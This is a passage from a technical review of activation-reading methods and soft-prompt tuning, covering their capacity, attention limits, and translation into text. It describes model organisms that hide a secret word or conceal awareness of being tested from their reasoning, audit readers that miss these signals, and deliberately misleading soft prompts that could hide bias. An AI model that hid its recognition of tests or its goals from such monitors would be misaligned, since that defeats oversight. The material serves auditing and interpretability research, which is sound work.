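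*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a stricter test of individual claims, which reverses each important claim in turn instead of deleting it. If reversing a claim doesn't make the rebuilt vector worse, a good reconstruction is no evidence that the claim is true.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) changes the training to reduce false claims. Chen measures useful information, support from the context and writing quality separately, because training can improve the first while making the others worse. Chen's method, Flow-NLA, models the range of vectors that fit a description instead of predicting a single one. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

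Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims. Their tests include finding out whether a hint misled a model and whether a model made something up without saying so. Scores on all their tests improved early in training, but some fell with further training, so it's worth testing several versions from a training run, not just the last.

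### What a reader fails to report

A reader may also fail to report information that the vector contains. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether training an oracle on a particular model helps it find that model's secret. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about one of five secret words, then trained oracles on hidden states from these copies.

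The training had the opposite effect and made oracles less likely to name the secret word. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named it 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret, and to 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret. A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached it but didn't appear in its answer.

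One possible reason is that the secret influenced every hidden state in the oracle's training data. A signal that is always present doesn't help distinguish examples, so the oracle may learn to ignore it. The effect was much smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read. Still, an auditor should prefer a reader trained on the model from before the suspicious fine-tuning, if that version is available.

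Probes need controls as well. In the same study, probes identified the secret word almost perfectly, even when the model was responding to unrelated requests. But the training and test data both included hidden states from the same fine-tuned copies of the model, so the probes may have learned to recognize each copy rather than its secret word.

A secret word is also the same in every conversation, whereas many things an auditor wants to know change from one prompt to the next. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a test for this harder case in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol "§" to its answer whenever it recognized a prompt as a test, and to avoid mentioning this in its reasoning. Whether the symbol appeared gave them a label for each response.

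They then gave activation oracles hidden states from before the symbol appeared, and asked whether the model believed it was in a test or in real use. They compared the logits of the two answers and averaged over both orders of the options, so that a preference for the first option wouldn't affect the result. The oracles didn't consistently do better than chance, and neither did linear probes or another method that converts hidden states into words. The symbol may not perfectly match the model's recognition of a test, but the result is a reason not to treat a reader's "no" as evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test.

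### A checklist

1. Inject the receiving model's own hidden state back into its original place. If the output changes, look for a fault in the code.
2. Ask the same question with no vector, with a random vector of equal norm, and with a hidden state from an input that has a different known answer.
3. Give the source text to a model without any vector. If it answers equally well, the reading hasn't shown anything beyond the text.
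4. Test the reader on a fact that isn't in the text or in the reader's own training. If possible, compare hidden states from identical words in different contexts.
5. For yes-or-no questions, compare the probabilities of the answers and report the AUC. Try several wordings and both orders of the options.
6. For open questions, sample about ten answers and keep those that mostly agree. Check that the agreed answer changes with the vector.
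7. In a long description, ignore words with a low relevancy score. Give more weight to themes than to details, and to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.
8. Before treating silence as evidence, show that the reader can report a known fact of the same kind. Try hidden states from more tokens and other layers, and a reader trained on an earlier version of the model.
9. Confirm important findings with another method, such as searching the training data or changing the hidden states and observing what the model does.

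## Learning a soft prompt for a frozen model

Researchers can choose a behaviour and use gradient descent to find a soft prompt that produces it, instead of starting from a vector that a network has computed. This method can adapt a frozen model to a task, make it recite a text, or teach it a new concept using one vector that stands in for a word.

### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning is the version that Lester and colleagues introduced, in which the learned vectors enter only at the input. To make a model label film reviews, for example, the steps are:

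1. Collect pairs of an input x (a review) and a desired output y ("positive" or "negative").
2. Choose a number of vectors, n, and give them starting values.
3. Place the vectors in front of the review's token embeddings, run the model and measure how improbable it makes the desired output.
4. Compute how that loss changes with each entry of the n vectors, and move the entries slightly in the direction that lowers it.
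5. Repeat with more examples, then save the vectors.

Writing P for the n vectors together, the objective is to minimize

L(P) = − sum over examples and tokens t of log p(yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

During training, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of each output, a practice called teacher forcing. Gradients pass back through all the frozen layers to reach the soft prompt P, so training still takes a lot of memory, but the prompt itself is tiny. For a model of width 4,096, a prompt of 20 vectors contains 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, about 0.001% of the parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter model.

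Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, with T5 models of five sizes. It did worse than fine-tuning on the smaller models, but the difference shrank as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters, prompt tuning matched a model fine-tuned on all the tasks together, with over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters.

The other choices also mattered less in larger models. In tests with 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors, most models needed more than one, and going beyond 20 helped only slightly, but the largest model did well with a single vector. Starting the vectors from embeddings of the possible answers worked best and starting from random numbers worked worst, except on the largest model, where the choice made no difference. The trained vectors didn't correspond to recognizable words, apart from any answer words they had started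 from.

A soft prompt can also fail because of how the model was originally trained. T5 first learned to fill gaps in a text, starting every output with a special marker. When Lester and colleagues tuned prompts for T5 models, some mid-sized versions scored 0% on many tasks because they never produced a valid answer. Further training on ordinary text, done once before any prompt tuning, largely fixed this.

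### Prefix tuning

Li and Liang introduced prefix tuning, which supplies learned vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. In each attention layer, later tokens get information from an earlier position through two vectors, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much attention the position receives, and the value is what the position contributes. Prefix tuning learns these keys and values directly. In a model with 32 layers and keys and values of width 4,096, a prefix of 20 positions has 20 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 = 5,242,880 numbers, 64 times as many as a soft prompt of the same length.

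Li and Liang used GPT-2 Medium to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with sentences that people wrote.

| What they trained | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All the model's weights | 68.2 |
| A prefix at every layer | 69.7 |
| 1 vector at the input | 48.1 |
| 10 vectors at the input | 62.2 |
| 20 vectors at the input | 61.9 |

The full prefix has many more numbers to adjust, but that alone probably doesn't explain its advantage, since doubling the input vectors from 10 to 20 didn't help. GPT-2 Medium has only 345 million parameters, so the weak results from training only the input vectors also fit the finding that prompt tuning needs a large model.

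Longer prefixes improved results up to about 10 positions on this kind of task and about 200 on summarizing news articles. Beyond that, the training loss kept falling while test results got slightly worse, a sign of overfitting. With small training sets of 50 to 500 examples, prefix tuning beat fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average. The prefix's starting values mattered most with these small sets, where activations from real words worked much better than random numbers, even if the words were irrelevant, like "elephant".

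Training the prefix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang used a large neural network to generate it from a smaller matrix, then discarded the network and matrix after training. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* that generating the prefix this way helps because it gives the keys and values a shared structure, which takes fewer examples to learn.

### How much one vector can carry

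In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used the same training procedure to make frozen models reproduce particular texts. They trained a separate input vector for each text, with no other input, for up to 5,000 steps. They counted a text length as successful if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing.

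Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of text from one vector. The texts came from old books, which the model may have memorized, but it did equally well on fan fiction published after its release. It also reproduced 792 tokens of random dictionary words.

To explain the difference between ordinary and random text, they measured each text's cross-entropy, which is the total surprise it causes the model. A token with probability 1/8 contributes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the text's cross-entropy H is the sum over its tokens. The vector's contribution is the reduction it causes:

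information gain = H(text) − H(text, given the vector)

| Model | Longest book text (tokens) | Longest random text (tokens) | Gain on books (bits) | Gain on random text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The longest book texts a vector can hold are up to 2.2 times as long as the longest random ones, but for the Llama models the vector removes nearly the same number of bits from both kinds of text. Each model therefore seems to have a roughly fixed capacity in bits. If one vector can remove 4,800 bits, it can hold 1,600 tokens that carry 3 bits each or 800 that carry 6. When a text exceeds the limit, the vector still removes about the same number of bits, and the remaining uncertainty causes errors.

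The number of tokens a model can reproduce grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, at least at first. Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens from sixteen vectors. Replacing text with vectors saves input positions but not storage. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, more than the 1,568-token text takes up as ordinary characters.

Meeting the 99% threshold also doesn't guarantee that the model can generate the text by itself. The threshold allows 15 wrong tokens in 1,568, and under teacher forcing an error has no effect on later predictions. In ordinary generation, one wrong token can make everything after it wrong. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and got 99.96% accuracy under teacher forcing, but only 40% on average when the model generated the text by itself. The accuracy of the generated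 text varied so much between texts that many must have come out either almost perfect or almost entirely wrong.

Their own method adds one token at a time and continues only as long as the model reproduces the text exactly. It reached 1,438 tokens on average, all of them correct in ordinary generation, so the original capacity estimate was only slightly too high.

### Reproducing a text without representing its meaning

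Training optimizes the vector only to make the model output the right tokens. The vector could do this by representing what the text is about, or by pushing the model into an unusual internal state that happens to produce those tokens.

Several results point to the latter. Random words have no overall meaning to represent, yet the model can reproduce hundreds of them. Kuratov and colleagues also trained several vectors for the same text from different starting values. Two vectors for the same text were often no more alike than two for different texts, and points on the straight line between two working vectors produced errors. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, got a frozen model to output many tokens in a single pass, without feeding any of them back in. The learned vectors can therefore specify a text without the model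 building it up word by word.

Tarasov and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can use such a vector for anything else. For each multiple-choice question, they trained a vector to make the model reproduce the question's text, then placed the vector in front of that text. A vector that meant the same as the text would be redundant and should do little harm. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 64% to 43% on a set of science questions, where guessing gives 25%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place had little effect.

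They then blocked attention to the vector at selected layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag but left the model unable to reproduce the text. Attention to the vector was highest in the late layers, but blocking it in any one of them changed little. The early computation that produces the text therefore also seems to disrupt the model's ordinary processing.

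A vector that does this damage could still represent some of a text's meaning. But exactly reproducing the text isn't evidence of that, and doesn't show that a model could describe the vector or answer questions about it.

### What a prefix does to an attention head

A prefix can make a model produce a chosen text, but it may not be able to make the model perform every task. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derived a limit from how attention works.

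An attention head computes a score sᵢⱼ between the token at position i and each position j that it can attend to. It converts the scores into weights and averages the values vⱼ:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(sᵢⱼ) over all j

tᵢ = sum over j of Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Now add one prefix vector, with score sᵢ₀ and value v₀. The real tokens' scores stay the same, but the denominator grows to Z + exp(sᵢ₀). The prefix receives the weight

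a = exp(sᵢ₀) / (Z + exp(sᵢ₀))

and the weight on each real token becomes

exp(sᵢⱼ) / (Z + exp(sᵢ₀)) = (1 − a) Aᵢⱼ

Every real token's weight shrinks by the same factor, so their relative attention doesn't change. The new output is a weighted average of the prefix's value and the old output:

tᵢ′ = a v₀ + (1 − a) tᵢ

Suppose two real tokens have exponentiated attention scores of 3 and 1, and values of (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is (3, 1). Adding a prefix with an exponentiated score of 4 and a value of (−1, 5) gives the prefix a weight of 4/8 = 0.5. The real tokens' weights fall to 0.375 and 0.125, but their ratio stays at three to one. The output moves halfway towards the prefix's value, to (1, 3).

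The input determines a, and so how far the output moves, but v₀ is the same for every input. A prefix of n vectors has n values to mix, which allows more varied changes. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so even a long prefix acted much like a single fixed shift.

This result applies to one layer whose real-token inputs are unchanged. The prefix alters that layer's output, so it can change relative attention in the next. Ignoring everything between the two attention layers, the next layer's score between tokens i and j is tᵢ′ᵀH tⱼ′, where H is a fixed matrix from the model's weights. Substituting the formula above gives four terms:

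aᵢaⱼ v₀ᵀHv₀ + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼ tᵢᵀHv₀ + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) v₀ᵀHtⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ

Only the last term compares the two tokens' original outputs, using the same matrix H as before. Fine-tuning can change H, and therefore which pairs of tokens attend to each other.

### Selecting skills or learning new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers that process lists of numbers. Some learned only to sort in ascending order. Others learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number, and adding two to each number.

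| Pretraining | New task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after training weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | Descending sort | 0% | 85% |
| All four tasks | Any one of the four | 90–98% | – |
| All four tasks | Sort in ascending order, then add one | 93% | – |
| All four tasks | Replace each number with how often it occurs | 0% | 92% |

The model trained only on ascending sorts had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. Sorting in descending order requires attending to the largest first, which a prefix in the model's single layer can't produce. The counting task gives the fairest comparison because the prefix had as many trainable parameters as a low-rank update to the weights, so parameter count can't explain the prefix's failure.

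A fixed shift can still select one of the four learned tasks. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer computes the answers to all four at once, in different directions of the residual stream, and that the shift determines which answer the next part of the model outputs. In their plots, each prefix moved the activations into a separate cluster.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from probability theory. It treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that weighs the tasks from its training by how well each explains the input so far. A prompt acts as evidence that changes how much each task counts. For some target tasks, no evidence is enough, and only changing the model's weights will work.

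It is less clear how far these limits apply to large language models. Their pretraining covers so many tasks that selecting and combining skills the models already have may be enough for most purposes, which would explain the strong results on SuperGLUE. In a 2023 workshop version of their paper, Petrov and colleagues called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than fine-tuning, but by April 2024 they had softened this to "potentially less expressive".

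They propose that if prefix tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task needs. The T5 models that scored 0% are a reason to be cautious about this inference, since they had difficulty producing an answer in the right form.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes that prefix tuning performs poorly in practice because it leaves attention unchanged. In its experiments on large models, prefixes changed the attention pattern considerably and still performed badly. This is compatible with the derivation, because attention can change in later layers and the prefix takes weight from real tokens in every layer. The paper instead attributes the poor performance to a trade-off between the lengths of the prefix and the input, which also follows from the formula for a. If the prefix's exponentiated score is 4 and each real token's is 1, the prefix gets half the attention with 4 real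 tokens but only 1% with 396. A prefix strong enough to affect long inputs may therefore overwhelm short ones.

### Why some proofs say a prompt can do anything

Other results seem to contradict these limits. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that there is a transformer that can approximate any function from a broad class when given the right soft prompt. They divided the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, gave each function its own prompt, and constructed a transformer that uses the prompt to look up the function. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a single attention head with a prefix can approximate any continuous function.

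These proofs use model weights chosen to suit the task, so they don't show what a prompt can do for an existing model. Wang and colleagues also constructed simple datasets that a given single-layer transformer can't memorize, however long the prompt is.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights. They proved that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class, again with a suitable soft prompt. Their construction copies a standard statistical method that predicts the value at a point x by averaging known values yₖ, giving more weight to examples whose xₖ is nearby:

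prediction = (sum of wₖ yₖ) / (sum of wₖ), where wₖ = exp(−|x − xₖ|² / 2h²)

Here h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An attention head also averages values using exponential weights. Hsu and Lai therefore solve for one prompt vector per example, whose score reproduces wₖ and whose value reproduces yₖ. They also raise the scores of all the prompt vectors until the real token has almost no weight.

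The averaging rule still holds here. As the prefix's total weight approaches 1, the old output fades out, leaving only the average of the prefix values. With many prefix vectors, that average can vary with the input in almost any way, because the input determines how attention is divided among them. The prompt in effect becomes a table of examples, and the model interpolates between them.

The table can get very long. For smooth functions of two variables, the error bound falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about 4 times as many vectors. With ten variables, it takes about 64 times as many. The vectors must also grow in magnitude as their number increases. Most language models normalize each vector before attention uses it, so a larger magnitude wouldn't raise the attention scores as it does in Hsu and Lai's simplified model.

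That growth in length also explains why their result doesn't contradict a limit proved by Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025). *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* proves that, for any transformer, the number of input-output pairs a prompt can make it memorize grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. If the vectors' norms are bounded, that number also has a ceiling, however long the prompt is.

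Meyer and colleagues also calculated that the construction in one of the earlier universality proofs needs a prompt with more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to memorize just two pairs of two-token sequences. Even when a suitable prompt of reasonable size exists, gradient descent may not find it. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) lists this among the open problems.

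## Finding out what a learned soft prompt says

A soft prompt can make a model do a task well, but nobody can read the thousands of numbers in it. Someone who wants to check it for a hidden bias, or use it with another model, needs a version in words. One method replaces each vector with the real token whose embedding is nearest, but the result can be completely wrong. Other methods get a model to write the words. The best tests replace the vectors with those words and check whether the effect is the same.

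### Looking up the nearest tokens

Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the tokens nearest to each vector in their own prompts. The tokens nearest to a trained vector often had related meanings, unlike those nearest to a random vector. The task's labels were also among the tokens nearest to the trained vectors, even when training started from random numbers. But in a prompt of 100 vectors, several vectors often had the same nearest tokens, and the whole sequence was hard to interpret.

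Replacing a soft prompt's vectors with their nearest tokens also loses all the improvement the prompt gave, as Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*. They suggest that token embeddings are so sparse that even the nearest one is usually far from the vector. The model also never receives points between these embeddings during its original training, so it may respond to them erratically.

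The text token nearest to a learned vector sometimes mainly shows where training started. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes prompts of one to three vectors that help a vision-language model find objects in images. Training started from the embedding of a space character, and afterwards the nearest text tokens were still close to the original ones. When the researchers left the object's name out of the request, so that the vectors had to stand in for it, the nearest image patches showed the object, but the nearest text tokens did not indicate what it was.

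### Prompts that spell out the wrong task

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how misleading the nearest tokens can be. They hypothesized that for any task and any text, there is a soft prompt whose nearest tokens spell out that text, but which does the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. To find such prompts, they added a penalty to the usual training loss:

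new loss = task loss + γ × (average squared distance from the target text's embeddings)

A larger γ keeps the vectors closer to the target text but lowers accuracy somewhat. The researchers trained prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks with γ = 0.01. The 62 target texts were instructions for other tasks and random passages, including a line of computer code. For comparison, the researchers also trained prompts of the same length from the same starting values without the penalty.

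| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Overlap between nearest tokens and target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five ratings (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| Topics of news articles (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective text (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

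One soft prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy even though its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The average relative loss of accuracy was about 1.5% whether the target text described the task correctly or was irrelevant to it.

The overlap stayed below 60% with only four vectors but was almost perfect with 14 or more. The match was also easier to achieve in larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

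Khashabi and colleagues built these prompts deliberately, so their results don't show that ordinary training produces equally misleading ones. Some imperfect matches also contained a clue to the task. In one prompt for rating films, the nearest tokens read "terrible sheep" instead of the intended "passive sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five ratings. But a version that matched the intended text exactly worked nearly as well. A company could therefore supply a soft prompt that discriminates against a minority when ranking job applicants, and show customers a harmless list of nearest tokens.

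### How a vector can be near a word but act differently

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The vector (1, 0, 5) is nearer to the first, at a distance of 5, than to the second, at about 5.2. The first token would still be nearest if the 5 were any other number, because both embeddings have 0 in the third dimension. But the model's layers may respond strongly to that dimension. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites a finding by Bailey and colleagues that soft prompts lie outside the usual distribution of token embeddings.

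A vector can also be close to a token's embedding and still have a different effect. Infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token, including every vector less than halfway from that token's embedding to the next nearest one. In GPT-2 Large, whose width is 1,280, a 14-vector prompt has 17,920 numbers that training can adjust slightly. Each layer can amplify these changes, which may be why misleading prompts are easier to find in deeper models.

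Looking up the nearest token also discards most of what a vector can hold. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens, so naming one conveys at most 17 bits. The vectors that Kuratov and colleagues trained for the same model could each supply more than 4,500 bits about a text.

### Letting the model process the prompt first

A soft prompt's effect depends on how the model's layers process it, so Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, read it after some of that processing. Their method, InSPEcT, uses *Patchscopes* to move the hidden states from all the soft prompt's positions into a receiving prompt. The receiving prompt lists a few unrelated classification tasks, such as identifying an email as spam or not spam, followed by one placeholder for each hidden state. The model should then continue the list with a description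 of the soft prompt's task.

They tested this on two Llama models, using prompts of 7 to 56 vectors for four of Khashabi and colleagues' tasks. They left out TREC because both accuracy and readability were low. The best descriptions named every label and closely matched the wording of reference descriptions. One description, for news articles, listed "World, Technology, Business, Sports, and Politics", where only "Politics" is wrong.

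The descriptions generally improved as training made the soft prompts more accurate. This is evidence that the descriptions depend on what the prompt learned, because a model that only guessed a common kind of task would do equally well with an untrained prompt. Longer soft prompts also produced better descriptions, perhaps because each vector had to hold fewer features of the task.

Ramati and colleagues then looked for biases in soft prompts trained on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI tend to appear with particular labels, and a model can learn to use them as shortcuts. The researchers changed the receiving prompt to request the features used for each label, then counted known shortcut words in the output. These words became more common from the start of training, while two comparison groups of words became slightly less common.

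The shortcut words also helped predict the model's mistakes. Suppose 65% of the examples containing "outside" really have the answer "entailment", but the model gives that answer for 70% of them. Its bias for that word is then 5 percentage points. The bias was usually positive for shortcut words that appeared in InSPEcT's output, and about zero on average for those that didn't. But bias and the number of shortcut words in the output could both increase as training goes on, so comparing prompts at the same stage of training would be a stricter test.

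A word missing from a description is harder to interpret. For the five-rating film task, the descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Given the soft prompts being described, the model labelled half of the "terrible" reviews "bad", but labelled 43% correctly. The soft prompts must therefore have kept some of the distinction between "terrible" and "bad".

### Training a translator

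InSPEcT depends heavily on the choice of layers. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) tried all 1,024 pairs of source and injection layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that most produced nonsense. They instead fine-tuned a copy of the model to turn soft prompts into text.

Fine-tuning requires many soft prompts with known descriptions. The dataset contains 5,500 generated classification tasks, each with five related labels and a trained soft prompt of 20 vectors. The translator learned to produce the list of labels from the vectors. On tasks held out from training, it named 80% of the labels on average, while InSPEcT named none. InSPEcT used the pair of layers that performed best in a search on a subset of the training tasks.

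Naming labels is a fairly easy test, because anyone with a soft prompt can run it on a few inputs and see which labels the model outputs. Kongsomjit and colleagues therefore trained a second translator on a more varied set of 539 tasks with written instructions, and used its descriptions as ordinary prompts on 96 other tasks. They sampled ten descriptions per task and picked the one that worked best on training examples.

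When the model received the text translation, its outputs scored 0.22 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.70 when it received the soft prompt itself. Kongsomjit and colleagues describe this as keeping 32% of the soft prompt's performance. But on the training tasks, the real instructions scored only about 0.24, so much of the loss probably comes from using a short text instead of a soft prompt, not from translation errors.

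Some descriptions were only partly right. For Subj, the translator named both labels correctly but described the texts as Amazon food reviews. For the five-rating film task, it wrote an instruction to sort messages into invitations, retweets and information.

The translator could also read some soft prompts that performed poorly. With one, the model was only 41% accurate at choosing between "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow", but the translator's output included all five. Kongsomjit and colleagues think this contradicts the link Ramati and colleagues found between accuracy and readability. But labels this similar are hard to tell apart, so accuracy can be low even if the soft prompt represents the task well.

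Because the translator learned from task instructions, it can describe the task but not how the soft prompt gets the model to do it. It would probably not report a shortcut like those in SNLI.

### Readability and performance

Another approach is to search for a prompt that is readable from the start. Patel and colleagues did this with RLPrompt, which learns to write prompts made of real tokens. They rewarded it for accuracy on film reviews and for writing prompts with low perplexity, meaning that another language model assigns them high probability.

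| What the search rewarded | Accuracy | Example of a five-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" |
| Accuracy and some predictability | 71% | "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" |
| Predictability only | 50% | "Site Style Set Style :" |

The last prompt did no better than guessing. However, the more predictable prompts weren't really more readable. Some longer ones mostly repeated "Manager" or "Info", which is easy to predict but unrelated to films. The experiment therefore shows that optimizing for predictability lowers performance. It doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that there is a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance, because predictability is a poor measure of readability.

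A more recent method found prompts that were both more readable and more effective than those from token search. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, studied sequences of numbers written by a model whose instructions told it to love a certain animal. Training another model on such numbers can pass on the preference, even though the numbers never mention the animal. Their method, SALVE, tries to recover the original instructions:

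1. Train a soft prompt on the number sequences, in the position where a chat model normally receives its system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message).
2. Ask the same frozen model to state its system prompt, and sample possible first sentences.
3. Put each sentence in the system prompt as ordinary text, and measure how well the model then predicts the training data.
4. Keep the best four, sample continuations for each, and repeat.

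SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven methods that searched for text without training a soft prompt never named it. Several of them found gibberish that predicted the data better than the model's default prompt did, but SALVE's fluent text predicted the data even better. Step 3 matters because the model often gives a generic answer, such as "I am a helpful assistant."

These conditions were favourable because the numbers came from a model given written instructions, so a good prompt in words had to exist. A soft prompt for an arbitrary task may have no short equivalent in words. The recovered text can also contain made-up details. In a test on data selected to encourage flattery, one recovered prompt included a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". Hu and colleagues note that researchers don't yet fully understand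 why models can put soft prompts into words.

### Teaching a frozen model one new word

A soft prompt can also be a single vector that fits into ordinary sentences as a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added one token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, and trained only its embedding. To teach it a word for one-sentence answers, for example, they:

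1. Set the new embedding equal to that of an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
2. Added "Give me a ___ answer" to each question, with the new word in the gap.
3. Paired each question with a one-sentence answer and with the model's usual long answer.
4. Adjusted the embedding to make the short answer more likely and the long one less likely.

The five learned words worked less well outside their original wording. They produced 101% of the intended change in that wording, 75% in other wordings and 52% in requests that combined two learned words. Training with several wordings raised the results to 96% in other wordings and 76% in combined requests.

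Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the learned word for one-sentence answers. Gemma wrongly said the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "absence", "zero" and "lack". None of these means "short", but the researchers tested "lack" by replacing the learned word with it, as in "Give me a lack answer".

"Lack" shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so this was (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 65% of the intended change. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model that had never received the learned embedding, reducing the median length from 37 sentences to 4.

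Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models. It also worked on Gemini, so the effect must come partly from how models interpret the English word in this odd sentence. People might also give a shorter answer if asked for "a lack answer", so the claim that only machines respond this way needs testing on people. Other unusual words had mixed effects. "Text" produced 60% of the intended change, and "record" produced none.

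They repeated the test for seven behaviours, using synonyms obtained with a slightly different request. They also asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini turn the answers into a longer instruction. The percentages show how much of the intended change each one produced.

| Behaviour | Starting word | Learned word | Longer instruction | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | voluminous (24%) |
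| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | identical (58%) |
| One-sentence answers | accurate | 98% | 98% | statement (86%) |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | single (5%) |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | unparalleled (33%) |
| Refusals | single | 95% | 76% | nonfunctional (44%) |
| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | tiny (24%) |

Many of the synonyms probably describe the word that the vector started as, even though training had changed what the vector made the model do. The learned word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", which had almost no effect. The learned word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise".

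A synonym can also make sense to people but have little effect on the model. "Lengthy" describes a long answer well, but it produced only 13% of the intended change. A text therefore needs separate tests of whether it makes sense as a description and whether it works as a prompt.

The longer instructions worked much better, averaging 83%, though the learned words averaged 92%. But some of the answers demonstrated the behaviour as well as describing it. Gemma's descriptions of the word for "like" were full of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect Gemini copied this into its instruction.

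A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description either. The training answers for the "wrong answer" word were factually wrong or otherwise flawed. Gemma's description of such answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", and the resulting instruction was to produce random words and strings of characters. The instruction scored 127% because nonsense also counts as a wrong answer, but a person reading it would expect gibberish instead of plausible mistakes.

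Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, had earlier argued for giving a model's concepts new names, because a familiar name encourages people to assume the model draws the same distinctions they do. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a neural network that researchers gave this name because its activity matched human ratings of sentiment reasonably well. The same caution applies when the model itself produces the familiar word, as it did with "lack".

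## Inserting vectors into hidden layers to change behaviour

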